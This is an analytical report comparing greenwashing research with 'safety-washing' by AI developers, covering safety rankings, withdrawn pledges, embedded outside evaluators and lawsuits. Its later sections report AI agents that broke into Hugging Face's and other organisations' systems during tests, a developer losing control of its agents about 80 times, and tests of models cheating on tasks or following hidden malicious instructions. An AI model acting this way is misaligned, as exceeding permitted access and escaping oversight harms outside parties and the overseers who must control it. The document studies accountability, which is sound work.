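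The two studies covered different companies, and neither examined what the companies claimed. Their results therefore do not establish that analysts restrain greenwashing, even though a company that looks more responsible but pollutes more after losing an analyst has a wider gap between image and conduct. The result for ratings is also disputed. *Female Equity Analysts and Corporate Environmental and Social Performance* reports that environmental and social scores fell more after brokerage closures when companies lost female analysts than when they lost male ones. The effect may therefore depend on which analysts leave as well as how many.

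### Large companies and the loss of one analyst

Losing an analyst had the largest effect at companies that had few to begin with. Jing and colleagues found a clear rise in emissions among the third of affected companies with the least coverage, which averaged 4.5 analysts, but only weak evidence of a rise among the third with the most, which averaged 17.4. Irani and Oesch found the same pattern for earnings manipulation.

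Losing one analyst removes about 22% of the coverage at the first group of companies and 6% at the second, where the remaining 16 may be enough to monitor a company effectively. These results therefore don't show that analysts have no influence over large companies, because the studies can't show what would happen if a well-covered company lost all its analysts. Newspaper closures had their greatest effect at large firms, perhaps because a county often has no second newspaper to replace the one that closed.

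### Better disclosure and a wider gap

If analysts improve disclosure and conduct together, greenwashing should fall or stay the same. If they improve only disclosure, the result depends on what the company adds to its disclosures. The table shows some possible results for a company that claims to have cut its emissions by 10% when it has cut them by 4%. It assumes that fuller disclosure raises the disclosure score by half a standard deviation, and that a change of 3 percentage points in the actual cut moves the performance score by half a standard deviation too.

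| Effect of more analysts | Claimed cut | Actual cut | Exaggeration (points) | Change in gap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 10% | 4% | 6 | 0 |
| Disclosure and conduct improve | 7% | 7% | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure becomes fuller and more accurate | 4% | 4% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Company publishes more figures but repeats its claim | 10% | 4% | 6 | 0.5 |
| Company cuts environmental spending to meet a forecast | 10% | 1% | 9 | 0.5 |

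The gap score rises by the same amount in each of the last three rows, although exaggeration disappears in one, stays the same in another and grows in the third. A study using this score could therefore report that analysts increase greenwashing even if they had made companies more truthful.

The findings on disclosure quality and toxic emissions together suggest that the possibility in the second row is the most likely, at least where pollution is a financial risk. But they come from separate studies, and better disclosure isn't always more accurate, since a company can add figures, targets and tables to its report without correcting its main claim.

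### Direct tests of greenwashing

*Can Analyst Coverage Reduce Corporate ESG Greenwashing?* (2025) studies 1,395 listed Chinese companies from 2011 to 2021. It measures greenwashing as the gap between a company's Bloomberg rating for disclosure and its Huazheng rating for performance. A one-standard-deviation increase in coverage, or about 12 more analysts, was associated with a greenwashing score 4.3% of a standard deviation lower. The difference was larger at companies with less press coverage and fewer institutional investors, which is consistent with analysts making up for a lack of other scrutiny.

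*Watchdogs or Enablers?* reports the opposite, that companies followed by more analysts had higher greenwashing scores. It uses the same two ratings and covers 1,282 listed Chinese companies from 2012 to 2022. The relationship was stronger at companies that performed poorly and at those with good reputations, and weaker where star analysts were involved. This pattern fits the pressure hypothesis if star analysts are better at spotting false claims and if a good reputation gives managers more to protect.

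The two scores can't be identical, despite their shared sources. A standardised gap should average close to zero across the companies used to calculate it. The average is −0.022 in the 2025 study but −0.464 in the 2024 one. The 2024 ratings may have been standardised across a larger group of companies than the final sample. The studies also measure coverage differently, one as the number of analysts and the other as the logarithm of that number.

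The main estimates in both Chinese studies compare companies within an industry rather than each company with itself over time. Adhikari's result reversed when he compared each company with itself, so neither estimate is reliable evidence of the effect of adding an analyst.

Both studies try to isolate the effect of analysts by using the CSI 300, an index of 300 leading Chinese shares. Companies in the index attract more analysts, and the researchers assume that membership affects greenwashing only for this reason. One study still finds that analysts reduce greenwashing and the other that they increase it. The assumption is doubtful because membership also brings a company more attention from investors and the press. Irani and Oesch criticise a similar use of the American S&P 500, since a company may join an index because of news that also affects its reporting. In the 2025 study, the method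 makes the estimated effect 13 times as large, with 12 more analysts lowering the greenwashing score by more than half a standard deviation. An effect that large probably reflects more than the work of analysts.

The 2025 study also predicts each company's analyst coverage from the growth of the brokerages that followed it in 2011. A brokerage's growth has little to do with one company's greenwashing, but the prediction starts from the number of analysts the company had in 2011. Without a comparison of each company with itself over time, the prediction still largely reflects which companies were popular with analysts that year.

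The most convincing test in the 2025 study uses brokerage mergers. Greenwashing scores rose at companies that lost analysts, which had not differed significantly from the comparison companies in the two years before the mergers. This suggests that analysts act as monitors, but the test covers only six mergers, which affected 60 companies. Anything else that happened to the companies covered by one or two of these brokerages could have changed the result.

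Research summarised by the asset manager Mirova comes closer to measuring greenwashing, because it compares companies' apparent environmental performance with their real performance. Apparent performance rose by about 40% between 2015 and 2023, while real performance hardly changed. The gap tended to be narrower at companies with more analysts, and this pattern was stronger among small companies and heavy emitters. This again suggests that an extra analyst matters less at a large company, although companies that attract analysts may also differ in other ways.

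### The missing study

Most of the studies with strong designs measure emissions, disclosure or ratings. The Chinese merger test measures a gap, but only between two ratings. No study described here both uses a large set of brokerage closures and directly compares what each company claimed with what it did.

Such a study could start with the 303 cases in which Jing and colleagues observed a company before and after it lost an analyst. Researchers would collect every numerical environmental claim from the company's reports, advertisements and conference calls in both periods, without knowing which companies had lost an analyst. They would compare each claim with physical records for the same plants and pollutants, as Kim and Lyon did with the fuel that utilities burned. The researchers would need to record exaggerations and understatements separately, and keep companies that stopped making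 claims in the sample.

They would also have to follow plants that changed owners, because a company can lower its reported emissions by selling its dirtiest plants. Duchin and colleagues point out that sellers may have kept the plants whose pollution they could reduce and sold the others.

If analysts act mainly as monitors, companies should exaggerate their environmental record more after losing one, and most of all when the departing analyst had asked about pollution. If analysts act mainly as a source of pressure, companies that were about to miss their earnings forecasts should restore some of their environmental spending after losing one, which would bring their conduct closer to their claims. Comparing companies with few and many analysts would show whether either effect extends to the most visible companies.

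The main difficulty would be finding enough cases. Jing and colleagues found at least one environmental question in only about 14% of their annual observations. At that rate, about 43 of the 303 companies would have faced one in the year before they lost an analyst, and fewer would have faced one from the analyst who left.

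## How visible AI developers score on matching safety claims with conduct

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) make claims about safety much as utilities and oil companies make claims about the environment. They sign pledges to governments, publish policies for handling dangerous models and report the results of their own tests. Safety-washing, a term modelled on "greenwashing", is communication that makes an AI developer's safety record look better than it is. It can take the same forms as greenwashing. A developer could falsely claim to have run a test. It could practise selective disclosure by publishing the tests its model passed and withholding the ones it failed. It could also promise to test every model before release and then skip the tests when a rival is about to launch, which is an example of decoupling.

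In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), one reviewer criticised companies for "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences were marginal for the largest risks. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, calls this a safety-washing critique. The criticism is about comparisons with rivals, so a company could deserve it without misstating any fact about its own models.

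Most of these companies are frontier AI developers, which train some of the most capable AI models. Several groups have compared the companies' promises, disclosures and safety practices. Their rankings give some indication of whether better-known developers do better, though none of the groups calculates a gap between claims and conduct.

### How the companies rank

Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect model weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of a model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met.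 Two researchers independently scored each company and agreed on 76% of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The average score was 53%.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for evaluating and managing severe risks from their models. Four more joined later. Twelve of the twenty have published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

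*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about building their main models, the models' abilities and risks, and how people use them. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers had raised the standard for earning points, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test.

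The Future of Life Institute's index covers the widest range of evidence. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using company documents, news reports, independent model tests and the companies' survey answers. The index includes evidence up to 3 June 2026.

The table compares companies that appear in several of these rankings. A dash means that the researchers did not score the company.

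| Company | White House commitments | Transparency group | Seoul-style framework | Safety index grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Middle | Published | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | Middle | Published | C+ |
| Google | 77% | Middle | Published | C |
| Meta | 67% | Middle | Published | D+ |
| IBM | 53% | Top | Summary of practices | – |
| Alibaba | – | Middle | None | D− |
| xAI | – | Bottom | Published | F |
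| DeepSeek | – | Middle | None | F |
| Mistral | – | Bottom | None | F |

IBM is the most open of these companies about how it builds its models, but it hasn't published a framework for severe risks. xAI has published one and received a failing grade. The rankings measure different things, so a company's place in one is a poor guide to its place in another.

### Whether better-known developers rank higher

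Annual sales, a simple measure of a company's prominence, explain little of the ranking on the White House commitments. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta each had sales of more than $150 billion in 2024 and averaged about 60%. The seven signatories with sales of less than $10 billion (OpenAI, Anthropic, Palantir, Scale AI, Cohere, Stability AI and Inflection AI) averaged about 50%, as did the four companies in between.

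Companies known for their AI models did well whatever their sales, which these averages don't show. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI developers, and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Apple, one of the most famous companies in the world, came last with 13%, and without it the largest companies would average 71%. OpenAI and Anthropic came first and second, and without them the smallest companies would average 38%.

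This fits Marquis and Toffel's distinction between general visibility and visibility in a particular domain. People who worry about AI watch OpenAI more closely than they watch Apple. But Apple also signed a year after the first group and had only about five months to publish evidence before the researchers stopped collecting it.

On the transparency index, by contrast, companies that mainly sell to businesses scored higher than those that sell to the public or to both. The top scorers were IBM and two companies that few people outside the industry have heard of, AI21 Labs and Writer. All five Frontier Model Forum members in the index scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Stanny similarly found that many large companies gave minimal answers to CDP's climate questionnaire.

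OpenAI's rank in the transparency index has fallen as the company has grown. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025. AI21 Labs, meanwhile, raised its score from 25 to 66. Permanent differences such as a company's country can't explain the change in rankings, and the stricter standard is an unlikely cause because it applied to every company. But two companies are too few to show that growing fame makes developers secretive, and both might have disclosed less because competition increased.

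Well-known companies take most of the top places in the Future of Life Institute's index, but xAI ranked below Z.ai, which is little known outside China. xAI's chatbot, Grok, is built into the social network X, and the company's owner, Elon Musk, is among the most famous people in the world. DeepSeek, which was also well known by 2026, also failed.

### Other explanations for the rankings

Each ranking covers only about ten to twenty companies, all well known in their field. The rankings therefore can't show how a famous developer compares with an obscure one that publishes nothing and that researchers overlooked. With so few companies, a single one can also change the result, as Apple does among the largest signatories of the White House commitments.

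Fame is also hard to separate from money, nationality and purpose. The four highest-ranked companies in the Future of Life Institute's index are all American or American-owned. They can afford large safety teams, and Anthropic's founders set it up with safety as a stated aim. Chinese developers make fewer voluntary promises, which the institute thinks may be partly because binding rules and government guidance are important in China. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral said the index's framework did not suit its approach to developing models, which users can download and modify.

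Scores also depend on a company's willingness to cooperate. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. xAI, which had answered the previous survey but not this one, fell from fourth to seventh. The survey gave graders evidence they couldn't get elsewhere, and answering it was one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator was whether a company had endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that declined to sign could lose credit even if it had kept all its promises.

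A company's score on the transparency index also depends on the effort it puts into reporting. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that wrote their own reports for the index and six whose reports the researchers compiled. The first seven scored considerably higher. But effort can't explain every difference, because Anthropic did not write its own report and still satisfied nearly every indicator that OpenAI did, as well as others that OpenAI did not.

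### Documents and conduct

Wang and colleagues scored companies only on what they had published about themselves. This creates a problem similar to the size bias in environmental ratings, because a large developer has more staff to write documents. It also means that a false claim can earn a point. Let k be the share of its promises that a company keeps, w the share of those kept promises that it documents, and f the share of its broken promises that it convincingly claims to have kept. Its score is then

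score = kw + (1 − k)f

The first part is credit for real conduct and the second is credit for safety-washing. The figures below are invented.

| Developer | Promises kept (k) | Kept promises documented (w) | Broken promises presented as kept (f) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and honest | 80% | 50% | 0% | 40% |
| Large and misleading | 40% | 90% | 60% | 72% |

The small developer keeps twice as many promises but scores far lower. The two scores are close to the real averages of 41% for companies outside the Frontier Model Forum and 74% for its members. A high score is weak evidence against safety-washing, since a company skilled at safety-washing could get the same score, but this doesn't mean that the forum's members mislead anyone.

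Companies could earn some points in the study by Wang and colleagues with little or no change in conduct. Companies averaged 92% on the commitment to label AI-generated images and sound, largely because many of them made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even if a company's other conduct undermined those steps. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

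The transparency index measures only disclosure, which is one half of a gap score, so a low score shows that a company is secretive but not that it has misled anyone. METR's list records only whether a framework exists, and METR says that including a document doesn't mean it endorses the contents. The Midas Project (2025) did compare companies' frameworks with the promises made in Seoul, and concluded that most of the sixteen original signatories had not done everything they promised. Its examples included Meta and xAI as well as the less famous Mistral.

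The Future of Life Institute uses some evidence that companies don't control, such as lawsuits and outside tests of their models. But it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Being candid can also count against a company. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, and the institute criticised the delay. No other company disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, so some may have waited longer or done no outside testing at that stage.

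### A rough gap score

The institute's grades can be turned into a crude version of the gap score that environmental researchers use. The grade for information sharing represents what a company discloses, and the grade for current harms how its products perform. The harms grade covers independent safety tests, privacy, known incidents and military use. The table converts each letter grade to points on the American scale, where an A is 4 and an F is 0.

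| Company | Information sharing | Current harms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Mistral | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Anthropic | 3.3 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Meta | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | 1.0 | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 1.0 | 1.7 | −0.7 |

Most letter grades cover a range of 0.3 or 0.4 points, and an F covers everything below 0.7, so small differences mean nothing. The clearest division is between the three Chinese companies and the other six. Among the six, visibility makes little difference, since Mistral has about the same gap as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

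Companies that disclose more also tend to have better grades for harms. In the terms of environmental research, Anthropic resembles a "vocal green" firm, which performs well and publicizes it, more than a greenwasher. Mistral resembles a "silent brown" firm, which performs poorly and discloses little. But the harms grade depends partly on lawsuits and news reports, so it may make the most visible companies look worse than equally careless but less visible rivals, as a count of greenwashing accusations may.

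### Promises that companies rewrote

A developer can also close the gap between its claims and its conduct by weakening the claims. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models neared certain danger limits. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it.

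A developer's score therefore depends on which promise is used as the standard, much as the choice of baseline mattered in the Department of Energy's emissions registry. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4 in 2026. A developer could promise to pause in certain circumstances, remove the promise two years later, and then carry on when those circumstances arise. It would have followed its current policy but broken its original promise. If it had announced the change openly, nobody could call the new policy false, but it would already have received two years of credit for the old one.

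All four companies are among the best-known developers. Companies that never published a framework had no such pledge to withdraw, so a fair test of whether visible companies keep fewer promises would need to account for how many promises each company had made.

### Claims compared with behaviour

A few items in these rankings compare a specific claim with what a company did. Promises to publish are the simplest to check, because anyone can see whether a document has appeared. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Google published a model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 significantly late. A model card describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to release such documents. Google's fame did not prevent the lapse, though it may have made it easier to notice.

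The Future of Life Institute compared companies' whistleblowing policies with how they had treated employees who raised concerns. Reviewers judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not acted consistently with their policies. They gave Meta's policy reasonable marks but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which is close to decoupling. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, reviewers found little to assess and disagreed about what the absence of reported retaliation meant. An employee's complaint about a famous company is more likely to reach a newspaper, so the comparison can't show that lesser-known developers treat whistleblowers better.

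The institute also compared what company leaders say about safety with their companies' commercial and political conduct. It found a gap between the two at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, all of which are highly visible. This comparison relies more on judgement, because a chief executive's general statement of concern about AI seldom commits the company to supporting any particular law.

Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes how Gray Swan, an AI safety company, runs the same tests on many developers' models without waiting for an accusation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did best at completing tasks without cheating. One of Google's smaller models did badly on that test, but its most advanced models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.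 A model from Nvidia, one of the most valuable companies in the world, was the most vulnerable to such instructions. Prominent companies therefore didn't always do well, and a company's ranking depended on both the test and the model.

Gray Swan's results show how models behave, but not whether their developers described that behaviour accurately. Researchers could find out by first collecting each developer's published figures, then repeating the measurements under the same conditions. A company that claimed its model resisted 99% of attacks would have exaggerated if the model resisted only 80%, whatever its rank.

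## Whether scrutiny can restrain safety claims by AI developers

Research on greenwashing suggests that scrutiny restrains exaggeration when outsiders can check a claim and don't depend on the firm, and when exposure would harm the firm more than the claim benefited it. Silence must be risky too, or the firm can avoid scrutiny by publishing less. Outsiders began to examine frontier AI developers much more closely in 2026, mainly after OpenAI's AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) broke into another company's systems in July. The best-known developers now face the closest checks, but they negotiate many of the terms of those checks.

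### Who disclosed the incidents of 2026

Anyone who can run an AI model can test some of its developer's claims. In October, the Canadian developer Cohere reported a problem it had found while testing an Alibaba model, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Claims about what happens inside a company, such as how closely its staff supervise experiments, are harder to check because the company holds the records.

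The July breach hit Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own agents were responsible, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

In November, California sued OpenAI over the breach. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. A company in that position can make a false claim about its oversight without knowing it is false. An equivalent environmental claim would still count as greenwashing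 under Koch and Denner's definition, which doesn't require intention. But the state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier warning signs, and ignoring them would be harder to excuse.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had entered outside organisations' systems during security tests. Anadolu Agency reported that month that some of the tests dated back to April. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the Hugging Face breach set off a wave of similar admissions.

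| When (2026) | Who disclosed it | What they disclosed | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An attack on its platform | It was the victim |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its agents' responsibility for the attack | Hugging Face had told OpenAI about the attack |
| End of July | Anthropic | Breaches of outside organisations during tests | OpenAI's announcement |
| August | METR and Redwood Research | Independent findings on the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI brought in outside investigators |
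| October | OpenAI | Weaknesses in its monitoring of agents used inside the company | A state investigation was under way |

The sequence suggests that one outsider's disclosure can lead several companies to reveal more. It doesn't prove that Anthropic would otherwise have stayed quiet, since it might already have been preparing its announcement. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, also showed that outsiders can investigate what happened inside a developer if it cooperates. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, METR later investigated Anthropic's incidents.

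An incident that harms nobody outside the company has no victim to report it, so its discovery depends on the developer, its employees or an investigator with legal powers. California has tried to use such powers. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office announced that it had sent OpenAI a formal demand for information at the end of September. In November, it said OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hadn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) describes the state's accusation as one of stonewalling. The Vanguard USA quotes the complaint, which describes OpenAI's response as a "smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and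 redacted messages.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, had published technical and independent reports, and would continue to work with the Attorney General. Both accounts could be partly true if OpenAI published a lot about its most famous incident and little about the other 79.

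### What the embedded evaluators can see

An outside evaluator working inside the company might discover such incidents without waiting for a victim. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay committing the company to stronger outside assessment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to match the commitment, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Altman said the evaluators would have "employee-like access".

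Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive such access and would publish its assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers; Transluce, which builds tools for examining models' behaviour; and Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings.

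The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, with Apollo's terms at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
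| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI must approve most substantive conversations with employees |
| Company's power over reports | Narrowly defined redactions, but no veto over findings on risk | Redaction of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Evaluator's power to object | Can publicly question redactions | Can explain how redactions and refusals limit its conclusions |

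Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, but readers might not learn what the engineer said.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe these limits essential. Without it, a report that found no problems would look the same whether the evaluators examined everything or only what OpenAI chose to show them. The right also makes it harder for OpenAI to claim it didn't know about a problem. In Lyon and Maxwell's audit model, a firm can hide bad news because investors can't tell whether its manager has any. A recorded refusal would remove some of that doubt.

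OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise in several respects. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Ordinary employees can do both. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

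Tomek Korbak worked with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach until OpenAI fired him and two other safety employees. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was now quietly abandoning. He has first-hand knowledge of how OpenAI works with evaluators, but he has a grievance against his former employer. The published terms support his criticism, which makes it easier to accept.

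This episode is a small test of whether scrutiny restrains safety claims. Altman made his promise when public attention was intense, and it probably earned OpenAI some credit immediately. Two months later, outsiders compared the promise with the terms OpenAI offered evaluators and reported the difference within days. Scrutiny had not deterred the promise, but it may have improved the terms, since OpenAI could have offered much less.

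Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from late September in which developers promised to work with independent auditors. He thinks it plausible that the programme satisfies the accord but not Altman's stronger promise. OpenAI can therefore claim to have kept its word by mentioning only the accord.

### How independent the evaluators are

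In its October announcement, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. That rules out one conflict of interest, but an evaluator can depend on a developer in other ways. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

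Accenture is in a similar position to an analyst who covers a company while the analyst's employer seeks its investment banking business. It could conduct an honest and competent evaluation, but a damaging report might put other income at risk. Nonprofits that use their own funding, as some of those in talks with Anthropic would, don't have this problem. But they still need the developer to grant them access, and may fear losing it if their report is harsh.

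OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but helping a company improve its models doesn't necessarily involve checking what the company says about them. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

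Developers' control over publication also varies. Anthropic is creating three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the most limited level need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at this level and is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Evaluators at the intermediate level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly dispute. METR has similar publication rights, along with its employee-like access.

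A developer could truthfully say that several independent organisations evaluate its models, although only some of them can publish without permission. Judging the claim requires knowing what rights each evaluator has. According to CNA, both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible in later negotiations. It is unclear from the final terms whether public attention, METR's bargaining power or Anthropic's own preferences caused the change.

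Even a fully independent team can be too small to audit an AI developer. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer. He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedures. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security instead welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for. The team's size matters less when METR reports a problem than when it reports none, because six people may not have looked in the right place.

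OpenAI's arrangements are also short. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo will stay for four months and Transluce for six weeks. METR's work will focus on OpenAI's largest training run of one type. A developer that knows which run the evaluators will examine, and when they will leave, has less reason to fear exposure elsewhere, although these limits may suit a pilot and a narrow study can examine its subject thoroughly.

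### What a false claim could cost

California's lawsuit alleging that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive is the closest thing yet to a legal test of an AI developer's claims about its internal safety. The state can seek records that newspapers and campaigners can't get, and a court can decide whether the company's conduct matched its promises. No court has tested the allegations or found OpenAI liable.

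*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 for each violation. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company was seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A penalty equal to 1% of that valuation would require 5 million violations, which is possible only if the court counts something like the number of people misled.

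California also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from conduct the state considers unlawful. These remedies could cost far more than a fine, for example if an order delayed a major model. But part of the case rests on the claim that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers the public whether or not the company described it accurately. If California wins only on that ground, the court will have penalized OpenAI for unsafe conduct and not for a misleading claim. Other developers would then have a stronger reason to improve their tests, but not necessarily to describe them more honestly.

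At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press. The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of falsely assuring users that the product was safe. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a Russian report on the California case, mentions another suit, in which the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits ask a court to halt further AI development by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX.

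All the defendants in these cases are famous. OpenAI's spokesperson complained that California had singled the company out for a problem that every major developer has identified. This pattern fits the idea that prosecutors and campaigners, like the activists in Marquis and Toffel's account, prefer visible targets, and it supports the view that well-known developers risk more by overclaiming. A less prominent developer with equally poor controls might never be sued, particularly if its victim was less prominent than Hugging Face.

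The White House accord adds little to these costs because it is voluntary and creates no legal penalty for a company that breaks it, but it gives journalists and campaigners a written promise to compare with a company's behaviour. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, has also opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers, which could eventually reach companies that no state has sued.

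Investors may penalize AI developers before any court does. OpenAI lowered its fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, after investors showed less interest than it had expected. It also postponed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027. These changes followed months of bad publicity about safety, but investors were also worried about AI companies' spending and weaker demand, so it is unclear from the figures alone how much each factor contributed.

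### A promise withdrawn

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, even though it was well known and had built much of its reputation on safety. The case is a useful test of whether publicity protects safety promises.

Anthropic didn't keep the pledge, but investors didn't visibly punish it for long. The company listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each, above the expected range of $70 to $78, and trading opened at $111.50, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes the sum as a record. However, the company's rapid growth could have outweighed some loss of trust, and nobody can observe what its shares would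 have sold for if it had kept the pledge.

The episode may also be evidence that scrutiny worked. Suppose Anthropic's managers had come to doubt that they would pause while a rival continued. If they kept the pledge, they would have had to either make a costly pause or risk being exposed for breaking a well-known promise. Removing the pledge would have made the company's public position more accurate. If fear of exposure contributed to that decision, scrutiny restrained the claim without making the company any more likely to pause. Outsiders can't tell whether the company feared exposure or simply wanted more freedom, because either motive would lead to the same change.

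Anthropic has continued to promise caution. Amodei argued in his September essay that slowing down by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). On the day of the listing, he promised to pace the training and release of models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He added that the company wouldn't bend to business or political pressure.

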